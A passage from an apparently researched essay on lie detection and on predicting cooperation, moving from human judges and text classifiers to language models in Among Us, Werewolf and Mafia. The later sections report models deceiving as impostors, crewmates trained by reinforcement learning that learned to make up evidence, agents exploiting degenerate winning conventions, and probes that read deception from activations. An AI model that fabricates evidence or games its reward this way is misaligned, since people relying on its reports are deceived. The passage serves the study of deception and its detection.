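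Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg objected in 2015 that a statistically significant difference between averages doesn't make accurate classification possible. Suppose liars' faces speed up responses by a tenth of a standard deviation. With enough trials, an experimenter can be sure the difference exists. But anyone who used response speed to decide whether a face was a liar's would be right only 52% of the time. Response times would support the claim of a hidden skill only if they identified liars better than people's stated verdicts do.

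In 2015, Wen Ying Moi and David Shanks failed to reproduce earlier results suggesting that people detect lies better after a period of distraction than after careful thought.

Levine's exchange with Stel and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is about a similar claim. In their first experiment, Stel and colleagues made some participants trusting and others distrustful. The trusting participants correctly rated liars as more deceitful than honest speakers, by 1.07 standard deviations. The distrustful participants rated honest speakers as more deceitful, by 0.89 standard deviations, and by 2.09 in the second experiment. These effects are very large for a field where the usual figure is about 0.4 in the right direction.

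Levine accepts that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest statements, but in earlier experiments it also made them better at recognising lies, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He suspects that the results depend on who was speaking. Some people look as honest as they are, but nearly everyone misjudges smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. If half of all speakers are misleading in this way, there is a 31% chance that at least three of the four speakers in an experiment will be. People relying on intuition would do very badly in that experiment, and very well in one where at least three of the speakers were easy to judge.

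Levine's explanation is plausible, but it predicts that results will vary widely in both directions, so a small experiment can provide little evidence against it. If trusting and distrustful participants watched the same recordings, the choice of speakers can't by itself explain why their verdicts were opposite. An experiment with several hundred speakers would be a much better test. For now there is no good evidence of an unconscious skill that beats ordinary judgement, and the cues are weak, which is a reason to doubt that one exists.

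### What makes people more accurate

People are much better at detecting lies when they know something besides how the speaker behaves. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, set up an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who saw the speakers and also knew about the incentive were almost perfect at telling who was lying. A further experiment showed that this wasn't because the speakers were easy to read.

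This works only when liars and honest people have different incentives. The laptop buyer knows that the seller wants a deposit, but honest sellers want one too. Information that separates the two would help, such as the fact that this seller is about to close the account and leave the country.

Asking questions can also produce better information. In a field trial that Levine describes, Ormerod and Dando (2014) sent mock passengers with false stories through international airports. Security agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents trained to ask questions and assess the answers caught two-thirds. A full comparison would also require knowing how many real passengers each group wrongly suspected, but a 3% hit rate is hard to defend whatever the false-alarm rate. Levine's highly accurate experts, mentioned earlier, were also free to question people.

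Some interviewers try to make lying harder, for example by giving the speaker more to think about. A meta-analysis of such methods found an accuracy of 71%, against 56% for standard interviews, according to *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026). *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Bruno Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) tested a much simpler method, in which people judged a statement only by how detailed it was. They could consistently tell lies from truths, while people free to use any cue they liked performed at chance.

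This is compatible with Hartwig and Bond's finding that people already use the right cues. A judge can respond to detail and still add noise by also responding to competence, a baby face and other cues. Relying on detail alone removes that noise, but it doesn't make detail a stronger cue or stop a swindler from faking it.

Training improves people's ability to tell lies from truths only slightly. One meta-analysis put trained judges at 58% accuracy and untrained ones at 54%. According to figures that Levine quotes, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% but lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. The d-prime therefore rises only from about 0.18 to 0.28, while the truth bias almost disappears, so much of the effect of training is to make people more suspicious. The most recent of the three meta-analyses, by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, likewise found an improvement for lies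 and none for truths. It also found that training judges to attend to what people say works better than training them to attend to how people behave.

Some of the benefit of training may come just from being told to pay attention. When Levine and his colleagues based the training on cues that they knew were present in the test recordings, accuracy was 58%, compared with 56% after sham training and 50% with no training. People who buy training can't get this kind, because trainers can't study in advance the liars their customers will meet.

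### Software that reads statements

A computer can consider hundreds of features of a text at once and learn from thousands of labelled examples. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect human lies this way, covering 289 reports and 6,136 models. Researchers usually collect statements that they label true or deceptive, turn each one into numbers, train a model on some of them and test it on the others. The numbers might be counts of particular words or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent meaning.

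The results were complete enough to combine for 3,653 of the models, tested on 97 datasets. Their average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half of the statements were lies. If a model with this accuracy mistook lies for truths as often as truths for lies, its d-prime would be about 1.3, compared with 0.23 for people.

However, the comparison favours the software. Most of the models were trained on labelled statements from the same dataset as the test, so they had already received feedback on many examples of the same kind of lie. Bond and DePaulo excluded experiments in which the human judges had any training. A fair comparison would let people read a few hundred of the same labelled statements before the test.

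Unequal numbers of lies and truths also cause problems. When 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one class, the models' accuracy averaged 83.6%, while a program that always chose the larger class would have scored 90%. In a market where 10% of messages contain lies, a model that correctly classified 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths would be right about only 24% of the sellers it accused. That is twice the percentage for human judges, but the model would still accuse three honest sellers for every liar.

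Accuracy depended more on how researchers had collected and labelled their data than on which model they used:

| Choice | Change in predicted accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Experiments online instead of in person | +18.5 |
| Assigning people to lie or tell the truth without being able to verify what they said | +5.7 |
| Inferring lies from something plausible, such as a court's decision | −5.2 |
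| Embeddings instead of simple language features | +1.5 |
| Smaller pretrained language models, usually retrained for the task | +3.5 |
| Large language models, usually just prompted | −1.2 |
| Testing on a different dataset | −4.7 |

The figures in the second and third rows are relative to data with clear and verifiable labels. Only 12.46% of the reports used such data, for example descriptions of a video that the researchers had also seen. In another 38%, researchers asked people to lie or be honest but couldn't check whether they had complied. Someone asked to invent a holiday, for instance, may describe a real one with a few changes. In about a quarter of the reports, researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from readers' opinions, and the model then learns the readers' mistakes.

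Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. They appeared in only 12 of the reports in this comparison, and researchers had mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task, so the result doesn't show what a recent model could do with suitable training. It suggests that training on a huge amount of human writing, including many accounts of deception, doesn't by itself produce a good lie detector. Markowitz and Levine reported in 2025 that language models judging human speakers were biased toward calling them liars in some settings and toward believing them in others.

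Models lost an average of 4.7 points of accuracy on new datasets, but researchers had tested only about a quarter of them that way. In some studies accuracy fell to chance, for example when a model trained on false opinions had to judge false statements about plans. Levine found a similar problem with human cues.

Many of the datasets were also similar. Fake reviews featured in 41.5% of the reports, and 82% used only English. A quarter of the reports used a well-known collection of genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A model could do well on this collection by telling travellers from paid writers, but it would then do poorly on laptop sellers.

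### Comparing an offer with what it is worth

A lie about a deal can be detectable from more than its wording, because the liar usually gains from the lie. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to look for lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so anyone can promise support and attack instead.

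The researchers converted proposals from ordinary language into moves in the game. They then used part of CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how well each player would do under different combinations of moves. From these estimates they calculated three values:

- Bait is what the recipient stands to gain by accepting, if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch is what the recipient loses if they accept and the sender then breaks it.
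- Edge is what the sender gains when the recipient accepts and the sender betrays them.

Suppose the buyer in the laptop deal gains €8,000 if the seller ships and loses the €2,000 deposit if not. The bait is then €8,000, the switch is €10,000, and the edge is the €2,000 that a dishonest seller would keep. The same offer from an honest seller would give the same three numbers. These numbers are more informative in Diplomacy, because the gain from betrayal depends on the position on the board and is often small.

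A classifier combined the three values with the wording of each message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had recorded 80 of these messages as lies. The classifier flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, which gives a precision (the share of flagged messages that are lies) of 0.95. It missed the other 61 lies.

For comparison, the researchers gave Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, each message along with the state of the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves. It caught 55% of the lies but also flagged 45% of the honest messages (412 in all). Its d-prime is about 0.26, almost the same as people's in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and CICERO's prediction as evidence of lying, although a player often has several reasonable moves.

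Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could convert into moves. These included false excuses and insincere professions of loyalty. When experts corrected the conversion by hand, the share of lies it caught rose from 24% to 30%. Its one false alarm came from a player who could have gained by betraying a neighbour but kept the promise, because the method can measure a player's incentive to betray but can't predict whether the player will act on it.

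It also did less well on a second collection of games, some of which CICERO had played. Human reviewers compared what senders had promised with what they did, and found that 73% of the flagged messages were deceptive. This is still far better than the 28% the researchers achieved with a stricter method using Llama. However, some of the messages judged deceptive may have been broken promises rather than lies.

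### Whether 75% is a limit

Loconte and colleagues suggest that verbal lie detection has an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%, mainly because very different methods reach nearly the same accuracy. Trained people who score statements by hand for features such as sensory detail reach about 70%, and interviews that make lying harder reach 71%. The models average 74.4%, and newer kinds of model have hardly improved on older ones. If such different methods all stop at about the same accuracy, the obvious explanation is that the statements contain no more information about whether they are true.

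An average of 74% doesn't establish a limit on accuracy, because results varied a great deal between models and a mix of weak and strong detectors can produce that average. The methods also share some weaknesses. Mistaken labels alone can make a good detector look mediocre. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time will agree with the labels only 74% of the time, and a perfect model will appear to be 90% accurate. Better data would then raise the apparent limit even if the models didn't improve.

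Other flaws suggest that accuracy with an unfamiliar liar would be lower than 70%. A model can score well by telling travellers from paid writers rather than truths from lies, and researchers tested many of the manual methods on the same statements used to develop them. Accuracy was also much lower in face-to-face experiments than in online ones, though this may partly be because the online datasets were larger.

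Judges who knew about incentives were nearly perfect, and experts who asked their own questions also did better than 75%, so that figure is at most a limit on what can be learned from a statement by itself. This supports Levine's view that the skill lies in questioning people rather than reading them, though working out what they stand to gain seems to help too.

Loconte and colleagues propose combining the existing datasets into one large multilingual collection and training a general model of deception on it. This would also help show what causes the ceiling on accuracy, provided that the labels were reliable and the model was tested on kinds of lie missing from its training. If accuracy on those lies kept rising as the collection grew, the ceiling would have come from the earlier research, but if accuracy stayed flat, the statements themselves would be the more likely cause.

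## How well people predict who will cooperate

Most lie-detection experiments test how well people judge single statements, but the laptop buyer needs to predict whether the seller will ship the laptop. Someone who misses most individual lies might still predict this well, because the seller's character could show in many small ways over a conversation.

Researchers usually test this with the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the joint ventures described earlier. Each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

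### Strangers who talk before they play

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the classic experiment in 1993 as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single game with each of the others. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator took $3 and left the cooperator with nothing. The players could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce a promise. They also predicted what each partner would do, and the 198 predictions came out as follows:

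| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Player predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 |
| Player predicted defection | 16 | 21 |

The players predicted correctly 76.3% of the time. Because 73.7% of the choices were cooperative, someone who skipped the conversation and always predicted cooperation would have made only five more mistakes in 198 predictions.

Overall accuracy understates how well these players predicted defection, though. Only 26% of all choices were defections, but when players predicted one, they were right 57% of the time. They correctly predicted 40% of defections and mistook 11% of cooperative choices for defections, which gives a d-prime of about 1, compared with about 0.23 for people judging single statements.

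Later experiments have found less. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more and combined them with the original and two others, by Jeannette Brosig and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt. They measured skill with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator with the odds that the player predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The original table gives 5.5 before any statistical adjustment. These are the adjusted results for four of the other experiments and for all six together:

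| Experiment | Conversation | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes, pairs | 394 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 168 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 167 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes, pairs or groups of 3 | 283 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
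| All six combined | | 1,368 | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

People therefore have a slight ability to predict who will cooperate. On the same scale, the average judge of single statements in Bond and DePaulo's analysis scores about 1.4.

To illustrate an odds ratio of 2.19, suppose that 70% of partners cooperate and that a player predicts cooperation from 80% of the cooperators. The player will then also predict it from about 65% of the defectors. These predictions are right 67% of the time, less often than if the player always predicted cooperation, which would be right 70% of the time. They still contain information, because 43% of the partners predicted to defect actually do, compared with 30% of all partners. Whether this information is useful depends on the stakes. It could easily justify asking a seller who seems untrustworthy to accept a smaller deposit, but it wouldn't justify refusing every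 such seller if most purchases are profitable.

The results differed more between experiments than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that talking in larger groups dilutes what people learn about one another, since their only failure involved the largest groups. Their best result came from the study in which players knew their partners would find out what they chose. Perhaps players took promises more seriously there, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

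Some players announced that they would defect. Their partners believed them and were right in every known case. Sparks and colleagues left these players out because including them would have made partners look more perceptive than they were.

### When nobody knows that a game is coming

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) made an important change by not telling students there would be a game until after they had talked. The 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes. Each student could then keep $3 or give it to a partner, in which case the experimenters doubled it. Afterwards, the students guessed what their partners had done.

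They guessed correctly 109 times out of 206, compared with the 108 expected by chance. Since 66% of the choices were cooperative, always guessing cooperation would have been right 136 times.

The students seem to have based their guesses on their own choices rather than on their partners. In 87% of cases, the guess matched what the guesser had just done to that partner. The students had made their own choices first, so someone who had kept the money may have preferred to think the partner would keep it too. They may also have assumed that other people were like them.

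Outsiders who watched the conversations on video had no choice of their own to justify, but did little better. Viewers who learned about the game after watching guessed right 228 times out of 409, against about 210 expected by chance, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Viewers who knew about the game in advance were right 213 times out of 411, against 207 expected by chance. Those who learned about it afterward did well when judging people of the opposite sex, but Manson and colleagues had not predicted this and the result comes from 29 viewers, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

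More than 90% of the students treated both partners alike, which suggests there was a disposition for the guessers to detect, one that was fairly stable at least for that afternoon. But the guessers may have misread it. After the researchers accounted for the guessers' own choices, guessers expected more cooperation from students who scored higher on a scale of callousness and manipulation. Those students may well have been charming, which would be useful to a defector.

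The two research groups disagree about which design is the better test. Sparks and colleagues prefer an announced game, because defectors then have a reason to pose as cooperators. Manson and colleagues think an unannounced game is closer to how strangers meet, and that announcing the game turns the task into catching liars.

Surprisingly, people predict cooperation better when their partners have a reason to deceive them. The most likely explanation is that partners who know about the game talk about it. Knowing what to look for doesn't seem to be enough, since viewers who knew about the game in advance still did no better than chance. But the people they watched didn't know a decision was coming, so they said nothing about it.

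### Gestures and short videos

Frank's model requires that manner alone reveal who will cooperate, so small talk should have been enough to predict it. An earlier experiment with an unannounced game had suggested that it might be. Strangers predicted each other's generosity better after talking face to face than after typing to each other online, and those who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands and face gave less money.

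The researchers had picked these four gestures out of twelve, partly by checking which ones were associated with how much people gave, using the same conversations. This risks overfitting, which also made many cues to lying look stronger than they were. The researchers then had a humanoid robot make the gestures, and people expected less money from it than when it made other gestures. This confirmed that the gestures influence observers, but it didn't test whether they reveal anything about the people who make them.

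Manson and colleagues obtained the original coding instructions and counted the same gestures in their own recordings. Students who defected against both partners averaged 5.1 on the combined measure, and those who cooperated with both averaged 4.7, a difference well within what chance would produce. The gestures didn't predict anyone's guesses either.

Vogt, Efferson and Fehr (2013), in *Can we see inside?*, used 60-second videos for a more focused test of theory. Some of the people in the videos played a prisoner's dilemma, and others played a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating earns the most as long as the other player cooperates too. Cooperators in a stag hunt want others to recognise them, so evolution should have made the signs of cooperation reliable. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains by looking like a cooperator, so the signs should not help anyone predict who will cooperate.

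The results were the reverse. Raters did no better than chance for the stag hunt but beat chance for the prisoner's dilemma, where they tended to guess that women would cooperate more than men. If the women in the study did cooperate more, some of the raters' success could have come from this stereotype rather than from reading individuals. Vogt and colleagues also built two models to test whether this level of accuracy could support the evolution of cooperation, and concluded that it was probably too low.

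Frank's own data raise a similar problem. With the payoffs used earlier for Gauthier's argument, and half the population cooperating, cooperators do better than defectors only if the chance that two cooperators recognise each other is more than three times the chance that a defector fools a cooperator. In the 1993 experiment those chances would be about 79% and 60%. More suspicious players would be fooled less often, but they would also recognise each other less often, and with a d-prime of 1 they could never get the ratio much above 1.5.

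### Faces

People form impressions of trustworthiness quickly. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov (2006), in *First Impressions*, showed students photographs of faces for a tenth of a second. The students' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at about 0.7 with ratings from people who had looked for as long as they liked. Extra time mostly made people more confident in their ratings.

This result is about agreement between judges, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. If everyone trusts people with baby faces, judges will agree almost perfectly, whether or not such people are honest. Sparks and colleagues complain that psychologists often measure the accuracy of an impression by whether other judges share it or whether it matches the person's self-description, and seldom by whether it predicts their behavior.

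Judges can also lack both accuracy and agreement. In the small-talk experiment, six people guessed each choice, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. A language model or image classifier trained on people's ratings of faces will learn whatever the raters agree on, so it could reproduce human intuition very closely and still be useless to a buyer.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Astrid Hopfensitz and Wim De Neys (2013) made the best-known case for accuracy in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection*. Their participants decided whether to send money to strangers in photographs, and did slightly better than chance when the photographs showed only the face, without hair or clothing. More intelligent participants were no better at it, and memorising something at the same time did not make participants worse. Both results are roughly what one would expect from a specialised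 mechanism of the kind Cosmides and Tooby propose.

Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) looked for the same ability in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* and didn't find it. In one study, 131 students made trust decisions for money, and in another, 266 were paid for accurate predictions. Neither their decisions nor their predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved, and cropping the pictures made no difference.

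A 2022 meta-analysis by Yong Zhi Foo and colleagues, *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. At that strength, about 54% of people who look more trustworthy than average really are. A separate analysis of individual judges' accuracy found a correlation of 0.27, but the judges were better at recognising aggressive or sexually unfaithful people than at judging honesty or whether someone would return money. Foo and colleagues doubt that such accuracy has any practical use. It seems too weak to help the laptop buyer, who would be choosing among profile pictures that the sellers had selected themselves.

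### Large sums and promises

Laboratory games involve a few dollars, so players may not try very hard to deceive. The stakes are larger in several television game shows, where two finalists talk, and then each secretly chooses whether to share a jackpot. If both share, each takes half. If only one shares, the other takes everything, and if neither does, both leave with nothing.

In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) showed people recordings of a game show in which players chose whether to cooperate. The observers estimated how likely each player was to cooperate, before and after hearing the players talk. On average, they rated cooperators 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors (for example, 57% rather than 50%). They correctly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise.

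The promise is the more interesting of those two, because it is cheap talk, and a defector has the most to gain from being believed. Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder (2019) examined why such words still carry information in *Malleable Lies*, a study of the British show *Golden Balls*. They sorted players' statements in two ways, according to whether the player committed outright or only hinted, and whether the player attached a condition. The examples here are invented:

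| | No condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I am going to share." | "I'll share if you do." |
| Implicit | "I'm not a greedy person." | "It would be nice if we both went home with something." |

Players who hinted or attached conditions were less likely to cooperate. Turmunkh and colleagues attribute this to an aversion to lying. Many people who intend to take the money would still rather not lie outright, so they choose words they can later interpret as true. Someone who takes the jackpot after saying "I'm not a greedy person" can tell themselves that they needed the money, whereas "I am going to share" would be a plain lie.

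Suppose that 50 of 100 players intend to share and the other 50 intend to take everything. Of those who intend to share, 40 explicitly promise to and 10 say something vague. Of those who intend to take everything, 20 are willing to lie and make the same promise, while 30 say something vague. A listener who hears an explicit promise can then put the chance of sharing at 40 out of 60, or 67%. After a vague statement, the chance is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The listener can make these estimates by noticing whether the speaker avoided an explicit promise, without reading the speaker's face.

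This depends entirely on the 30 defectors who hedge. If they stopped minding an outright lie, all 50 defectors would promise to share. Only 40 of the 90 players who promised (44%) would then do so, and a promise would be a slightly bad sign. So conscience does leave a visible trace, as Frank supposed, though more in people's choice of words than in blushing. A player's manner may also help predict cooperation. Manson and colleagues report an experiment by Reed and colleagues in which players who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than players who showed contempt.

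An explicit promise also gives other people evidence if the speaker breaks it. If the seller writes "I will ship all forty on Thursday" and doesn't, the buyer can publish the message to show later buyers that the seller broke a promise. "You won't be disappointed" is much less useful as evidence. So where deals leave a record, a vague answer to a direct question should worry the buyer a little more than it would on a game show, because an honest seller has no reason to avoid being specific.

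It is unclear how much of this applies to software. A language model that is going to defect may hedge, either because it learned to from human writing or because its developers trained it to avoid flat falsehoods. It may also make a firm promise as readily as a vague one. In Bhandary and colleagues' resource game, agents often failed to do what they had announced. A buyer's program should check how often a seller's program has kept its explicit promises before giving them as much weight as a person's.

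### What the successful predictors may be doing

Knowing the base rate of cooperation explains much of people's raw accuracy. It can't explain an odds ratio above 1, because someone who predicts that everybody will cooperate makes the same prediction for cooperators and defectors. For the same reason, conversation that makes everyone more cooperative doesn't affect the odds ratio, although it does raise the raw accuracy of trusting players.

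Conversation could also produce an odds ratio above 1 by going better in some groups than in others. Suppose half of all pairs get on well. In those pairs, 90% of players cooperate and 90% predict cooperation. In the rest, both figures are 50%. Within each kind of pair, predictions are unrelated to what the partner does, so players aren't picking up on which partners will cooperate. But the odds ratio across all pairs is 2.4, slightly higher than the combined experiments found.

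The players in this example know that the conversation went well, but they haven't judged their partner's character, so their knowledge wouldn't help them predict how that partner will treat someone else. Sparks and colleagues accounted for the fact that predictions from one group are related, which keeps the margins of error accurate but doesn't show what the players were responding to. A better test would have players discuss an announced game with one partner and then play it with a different partner, while the first partner predicts the outcome.

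No one has yet done this on a large scale, but the evidence so far suggests that people predict cooperation better when they have talked with the partner about a specific decision and heard a plain commitment. The laptop buyer has only a message so far. The buyer would probably learn more by calling the seller tonight, asking whether all forty laptops will ship on Thursday, and listening for a yes than by studying the seller's wording or photograph for another hour.

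## Whether language models learn to detect deceivers by playing against them

People don't seem to get better at spotting liars after years of dealing with them, perhaps because nobody tells people which of their judgements were wrong. A program that runs a game can provide that feedback. If agents learn to detect deception by living among deceivers, a language model should get better at it by playing thousands of games of Werewolf or Avalon. In the experiments so far, models have learned to detect deceivers when researchers rewarded them for detection, but mostly not when researchers rewarded them only for winning.

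### Games without words

The early experiments used agents that couldn't talk. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes a game, Rescue the General, in which soldiers move around a grid and see only a few squares in each direction. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him, and one green soldier cuts wood. Blue soldiers can't see which team anyone else is on, so they have to work it out from how the others behave.

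The agents learned to play by reinforcement learning and also learned to estimate each player's team. In half of the training runs, the red soldier earned a bonus for misleading the others. The bonus was −log(ρ), where ρ is the factor by which an action should multiply an observer's belief in the soldier's true team. An action that doubles the observer's belief that the soldier is red lowers the soldier's reward by 0.69, and one that halves that belief raises the reward by 0.69.

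Blue soldiers gave the players' true teams an average probability of 0.707 against ordinary red soldiers and 0.617 against those with the bonus. According to Aitchison and colleagues, a blue soldier who knew only how many players each team had would score 0.659. The margins of error are 0.07 and 0.08, so neither result clearly differs from that baseline, though practice against a motivated deceiver may have left blue soldiers worse off than if they had watched nobody. The deception also did little to help the red soldier, who still lost most games.

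Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried something similar with a game called *Hidden Agenda*. Four crewmates carry fuel to their ship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The players periodically gather to vote, and they can communicate only through their votes, which the others can see. The agents earned 4 points for a win and lost 4 for a defeat, with smaller rewards for events such as collecting fuel or freezing a crewmate.

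With a standard learning method, all ten training runs ended with the impostor winning by freezing the crewmates. Kopparapu and colleagues then made two changes. They trained the network to predict every player's role, and they showed the true roles to the part of the network that estimates how well a game is going, but not to the part that chooses actions. With these changes, crewmates came to win mainly by voting out the impostor in three of ten runs and mainly by delivering fuel in two. The impostor still dominated the other five.

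In the runs where the crewmates did well, they had improved early at predicting roles. This suggests that learning to identify the impostor helped them win, although the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. In the runs that went badly, the crewmates won too rarely to learn what worked.

### How well language models detect without special training

A language model starts its first game of Werewolf with an advantage over these agents, because it has read a great deal about liars. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared 18 models in 2,054 games of Among Us, filling the seven seats at random. Each model had one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Elo ratings come from chess, and they rise with wins and fall with losses. The predicted chance that an impostor with rating R beats crewmates whose ratings average C is:

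1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

An impostor rated 1,600 should therefore beat crewmates averaging 1,500 about 64% of the time. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the others, but smaller models did about as well as they did when playing as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI has favoured deceiving over detecting. The ratings support this less strongly than they appear to, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and one crewmate among five affects the result less than one impostor among two. Crewmate ratings would therefore be similar even if the models differed a lot in skill. The models also date from April 2025 or earlier.

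Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) measured detection more directly in *WOLF*, a version of Werewolf with eight players. After each public statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. They flagged 702 of 1,228 deceptive statements (57%) and 213 of 483 honest ones (44%), for a d-prime of 0.33. People judging recorded statements have a d-prime of about 0.23, so the models were about as bad at detecting deception as people are.

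By these counts, 77% of the flagged statements were deceptive, although the paper gives the figure as 72%. But 72% of all the statements judged were deceptive by the speakers' own reports, so a player who flagged statements at random would have been right almost as often.

Those reports are doubtful as ground truth. Ordinary villagers, who had no role to hide, called 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. The models apparently counted hedging or leaving something out as deception. The paper's totals also conflict. It reports 100 games with about 32 statements each, but counts 324 statements in its main results and 7,320 in its summary.

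The seer and the doctor, who are both on the villagers' side, attracted more suspicion on average than the werewolves. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57% before the seer revealed what they knew and 49% afterwards. This pattern makes sense whatever the exact numbers, because an honest player with a secret can look a lot like a liar. The same could happen to a laptop seller who won't name a supplier for fear that the buyer will go there directly.

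### Whether models are harder to catch than people

In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia, played Mafia, also called Werewolf. GPT-4-Turbo then read transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people, and named two suspects in each. On average, it correctly named at least one mafia player in 52% of the transcripts from models and 59% of those from people, compared with the 38% and 40% that would be expected from guessing.

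Kao and colleagues may be right that the models deceived better than the people, but their evidence is weak. They had 35 games between models and counted each one several times, once for every day of play. Even if every transcript were independent, a gap this size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. On the fourth day the gap reversed, though only 17 games lasted that long. The models also averaged 110 words per message, compared with 6 for the people, so the detector was reading very different material.

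In the models' games, the detector found at least one mafia player in 31% of transcripts after the first day, which is no better than guessing, and in 69% by the third day. By then the players had said more and had voted, and the mafia had killed two people at night. Mafia players never kill one another, so the detector could rule out both victims. Doing only that and then guessing would succeed 46% of the time. The rest of the improvement could have come from what the players said or how they voted.

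### What probes find in Among Us

A model's activations can reveal more about whether it is being deceptive than its messages do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe on activations from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, using examples of honesty and dishonesty unrelated to the game Among Us. When they applied the probe to Phi-4's moves in the game, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

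This transfer is impressive, but the deception label nearly coincides with the impostor role, so the probe may have been detecting the role. If so, it would do slightly worse on lies than on deception, because impostors don't always lie, and the two AUROCs fit that pattern. Testing the probe only on impostors' statements, both honest and dishonest, could show whether it detects more than the role. Either way, the other players can't see a model's activations, so the probe doesn't show that playing the game teaches anyone to detect deception.

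### Rewarding listening and speaking separately

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a language model to detect deceivers in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their version of Among Us has four crewmates and one impostor, all played by a small language model called RWKV. After each message in a meeting, the program prompts every living crewmate to name the player it would vote for.

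The answers supply two training signals. For listening, the program penalises each crewmate by −log(p), where p is the probability it gives to the real impostor. The penalty is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. For speaking, a crewmate's reward is the change in the total probability that the living crewmates give to the impostor. If three crewmates put it at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker's reward is 0.6.

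Without training, the model won fewer than 20% of its games as crewmates. Training it with rewards for winning and completing tasks raised its win rate, and adding the listening signal produced another large improvement. The speaking signal added a little more. With both signals, crewmates won about twice as often as they did with the game rewards alone.

Sarkar and colleagues also took a model that had already learned to identify impostors and trained it further without the listening signal. It quickly lost the ability and began voting for everyone with equal probability, possibly because finishing tasks was an easier way to win. A model can therefore unlearn detection while its developers reward it for winning.

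The trained crewmates often named the impostor and gave evidence, for instance that a player had been leaving the room where the body was. But training also taught them to lie by making up evidence, because the speaking signal rewards a crewmate for convincing the others of the right answer, whether or not its reasons are true.

When all the crewmates learned together, some teams found ways to win without judging anyone. In some runs they said nothing in meetings and voted out whoever spoke. In others they all stayed in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. They won nearly every game this way, but an impostor that knew the convention could have beaten them easily. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate fixed during training, so that it couldn't learn them.

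The crewmates trained with this safeguard still won just over half their games against impostors that had trained against them. The listening and speaking signals also remained useful on different maps and with different numbers of players, including numbers not used in training.

### Training on wins alone

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement fine-tuning on a larger scale in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They began with six games and the simplest reward, 1 if the model's side won and 0 if it lost. The model controlled one player, whose role varied from game to game, and fixed language models controlled the others.

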